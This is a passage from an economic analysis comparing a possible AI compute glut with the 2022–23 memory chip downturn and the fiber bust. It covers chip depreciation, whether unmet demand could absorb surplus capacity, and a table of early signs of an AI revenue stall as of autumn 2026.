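The memory downturn of 2022 and 2023 was quicker. After buying many computers and phones during the pandemic, people bought fewer while manufacturers were still raising output. Micron spent about $12 billion on capital expenditure in the fiscal year that ended in September 2022. Its quarterly revenue fell from $8.6 billion in the spring of 2022 to $3.7 billion the following winter, and its inventory of unsold chips grew to about 235 days.

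Micron's gross margin fell from about 40% to minus 33% within two quarters. Much of the fall came from a write-down of unsold chips, but without it the margin would still have been only about 6%. Handy's forecast of a fall to near zero in two quarters therefore has a recent precedent, although margins in 2026 would be falling from a much higher level.

Memory makers could respond faster than the carriers had. Micron cut its capital spending to about $7 billion the next year and ran its factories below capacity. Demand for AI helped its revenue reach a record in the quarter ending in November 2024, two and a half years after the previous peak.

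| | US fiber | Micron's memory chips |
|---|---|---|
| Investment at the peak | Nearly $120 billion in 2000 for US network companies | About $12 billion in fiscal 2022 |
| Delay | About three years for a national network | About two years from projection to output, by Handy's account |
| Unused capacity | Over 95% of long-distance fiber | About 235 days of inventory |
| Recovery | Investment still below its peak after 22 years | Record revenue after two and a half years |

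### How AI chips differ

AI chips lose value faster than fiber. Fiber can last for decades, and a carrier can raise its capacity by replacing the equipment at each end. An AI chip competes with much better chips within a year or two. If an owner has four times the capacity it needs and demand doubles every year, demand catches up after two years. That delay hardly matters for fiber, but it uses up 40% of a chip's life if the chip lasts five years.

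Land, power connections and buildings are more like fiber, because later generations of chips can use them. After an AI bust, the next builder could get power and buildings cheaply, as later internet companies did with fiber, but would still want new chips.

A lab without customers can also use surplus compute to run experiments, an option carriers did not have with surplus fiber. This makes surplus compute more useful to AI progress, but the experiments produce no immediate income for the people who financed it.

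The owners also differ. Many fiber companies had large debts and no other business, which makes them more like today's neoclouds than like Amazon or Alphabet. Equipment makers such as Lucent lent money to their customers during the fiber boom, much as NVIDIA guarantees leases today, and lost some of it when the customers failed.

### Whether unmet demand would absorb the surplus

An optimist might reply that a surplus is unlikely because so many customers are waiting for compute. There is plenty of evidence of a shortage. Duprey reports that NVIDIA's competitor AMD says demand exceeds its supply, and that Micron has commitments for more than 75% of its fiscal 2027 shipments. Coherent, which makes optical parts for data centers, has sold nearly everything it can make in 2027 and is taking 2028 orders. TechRadar reports that Samsung has sold all of its high-bandwidth memory for 2027.

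The reply is strong if only one lab has a problem, since NVIDIA's waiting customers could take over that lab's orders. It also works fairly well if growth only slows. In the example with 50% growth, the industry has about 18 gigawatts of excess capacity in 2029, but demand exceeds supply by 2031. Any waiting customers would use up the surplus sooner.

If revenue went flat, the same industry would have 30 gigawatts more capacity than its customers needed. Unmet demand could fill that capacity at current prices only if it were three times as large as all the demand labs were already serving. Suppliers' order books don't suggest a shortage that large. Those orders also depend on cloud companies' and labs' own forecasts of AI revenue, so if the forecasts fell, much of the unmet demand would disappear along with the orders. Long order books didn't protect chipmakers in 2022, soon after a general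 chip shortage had begun to ease.

Lower prices would attract new customers, but if the price of compute fell by three-quarters, total usage would have to quadruple to keep revenue constant.

### Early signs of a stall

A stall would appear in some figures long before others, because customers react to AI products within days while factories take years to respond. The table lists the signs in their likely order, with rough times from the start of the stall.

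| Sign | When it would appear | Situation in autumn 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Labs loosen usage limits or discount heavily | Weeks | Limits still common at Anthropic |
| Labs' run rates fall behind their forecasts | 1–3 months | OpenAI's flat for two months |
| Rents for running chips fall | 1–4 months | Up 30–50% in a quarter for two older chips |
| Labs end short rentals or sublet capacity | 3–6 months | Anthropic still renting more from SpaceX |
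| Memory contract prices fall | 3–9 months | Rise of 10–15% forecast for the fourth quarter |
| NVIDIA's supply commitments shrink or its inventory builds up | 6–12 months | Commitments up by $111 billion in a quarter |
| Cloud companies cut their capex plans | 6–12 months | NVIDIA expects a large rise in 2027 |
| TSMC slows its new factories | 1–2 years | New factory planned in October |
| Fewer gigawatts open each year | 1–3 years | Additions still growing |

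The memory forecast comes from the research firm TrendForce. Infobae reports it alongside an SK hynix estimate that the shortage could last until 2030. Such forecasts are weak evidence about a revenue stall, because forecasters also tend to learn of stalls late.

OpenAI's run rate is the only clear warning among these signs. Strong figures lower in the table don't rule out a stall that began in September, because it wouldn't have affected them yet. The high rents are better evidence against a general stall because they respond quickly. They are still consistent with a stall at OpenAI alone, if it is losing customers to Anthropic and Google.

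Share prices can move before any of these signs, but they are an unreliable signal. NVIDIA's shares fell more than 29% between the end of October and 20 November, despite strong quarterly results, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Selloff Deepens as CEO Exit Raises Questions Over AI Spending* (2026). Much of that fall followed the loss of its chief executive. The Korea Times reports that shares in Samsung and SK hynix fell by about a third in three months, after a quarter in which Samsung made the highest operating profit of any company in the world.

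Several of the other signs can also mislead. Rents for an old chip fall when a better one arrives, so rents for the newest chips or the price of a fixed amount of computing are more informative. Microsoft cut its 2026 spending plan in October because suppliers were late, but the total alone would suggest weak demand. The Straits Times reports that the neocloud Nebius expected its 2026 revenue to be at the low end of its forecast, which could also result from either late data centers or a lack of customers. If rents for new chips fell while suppliers were delivering on schedule and labs were loosening their usage limits, that would be much harder to explain without a stall.
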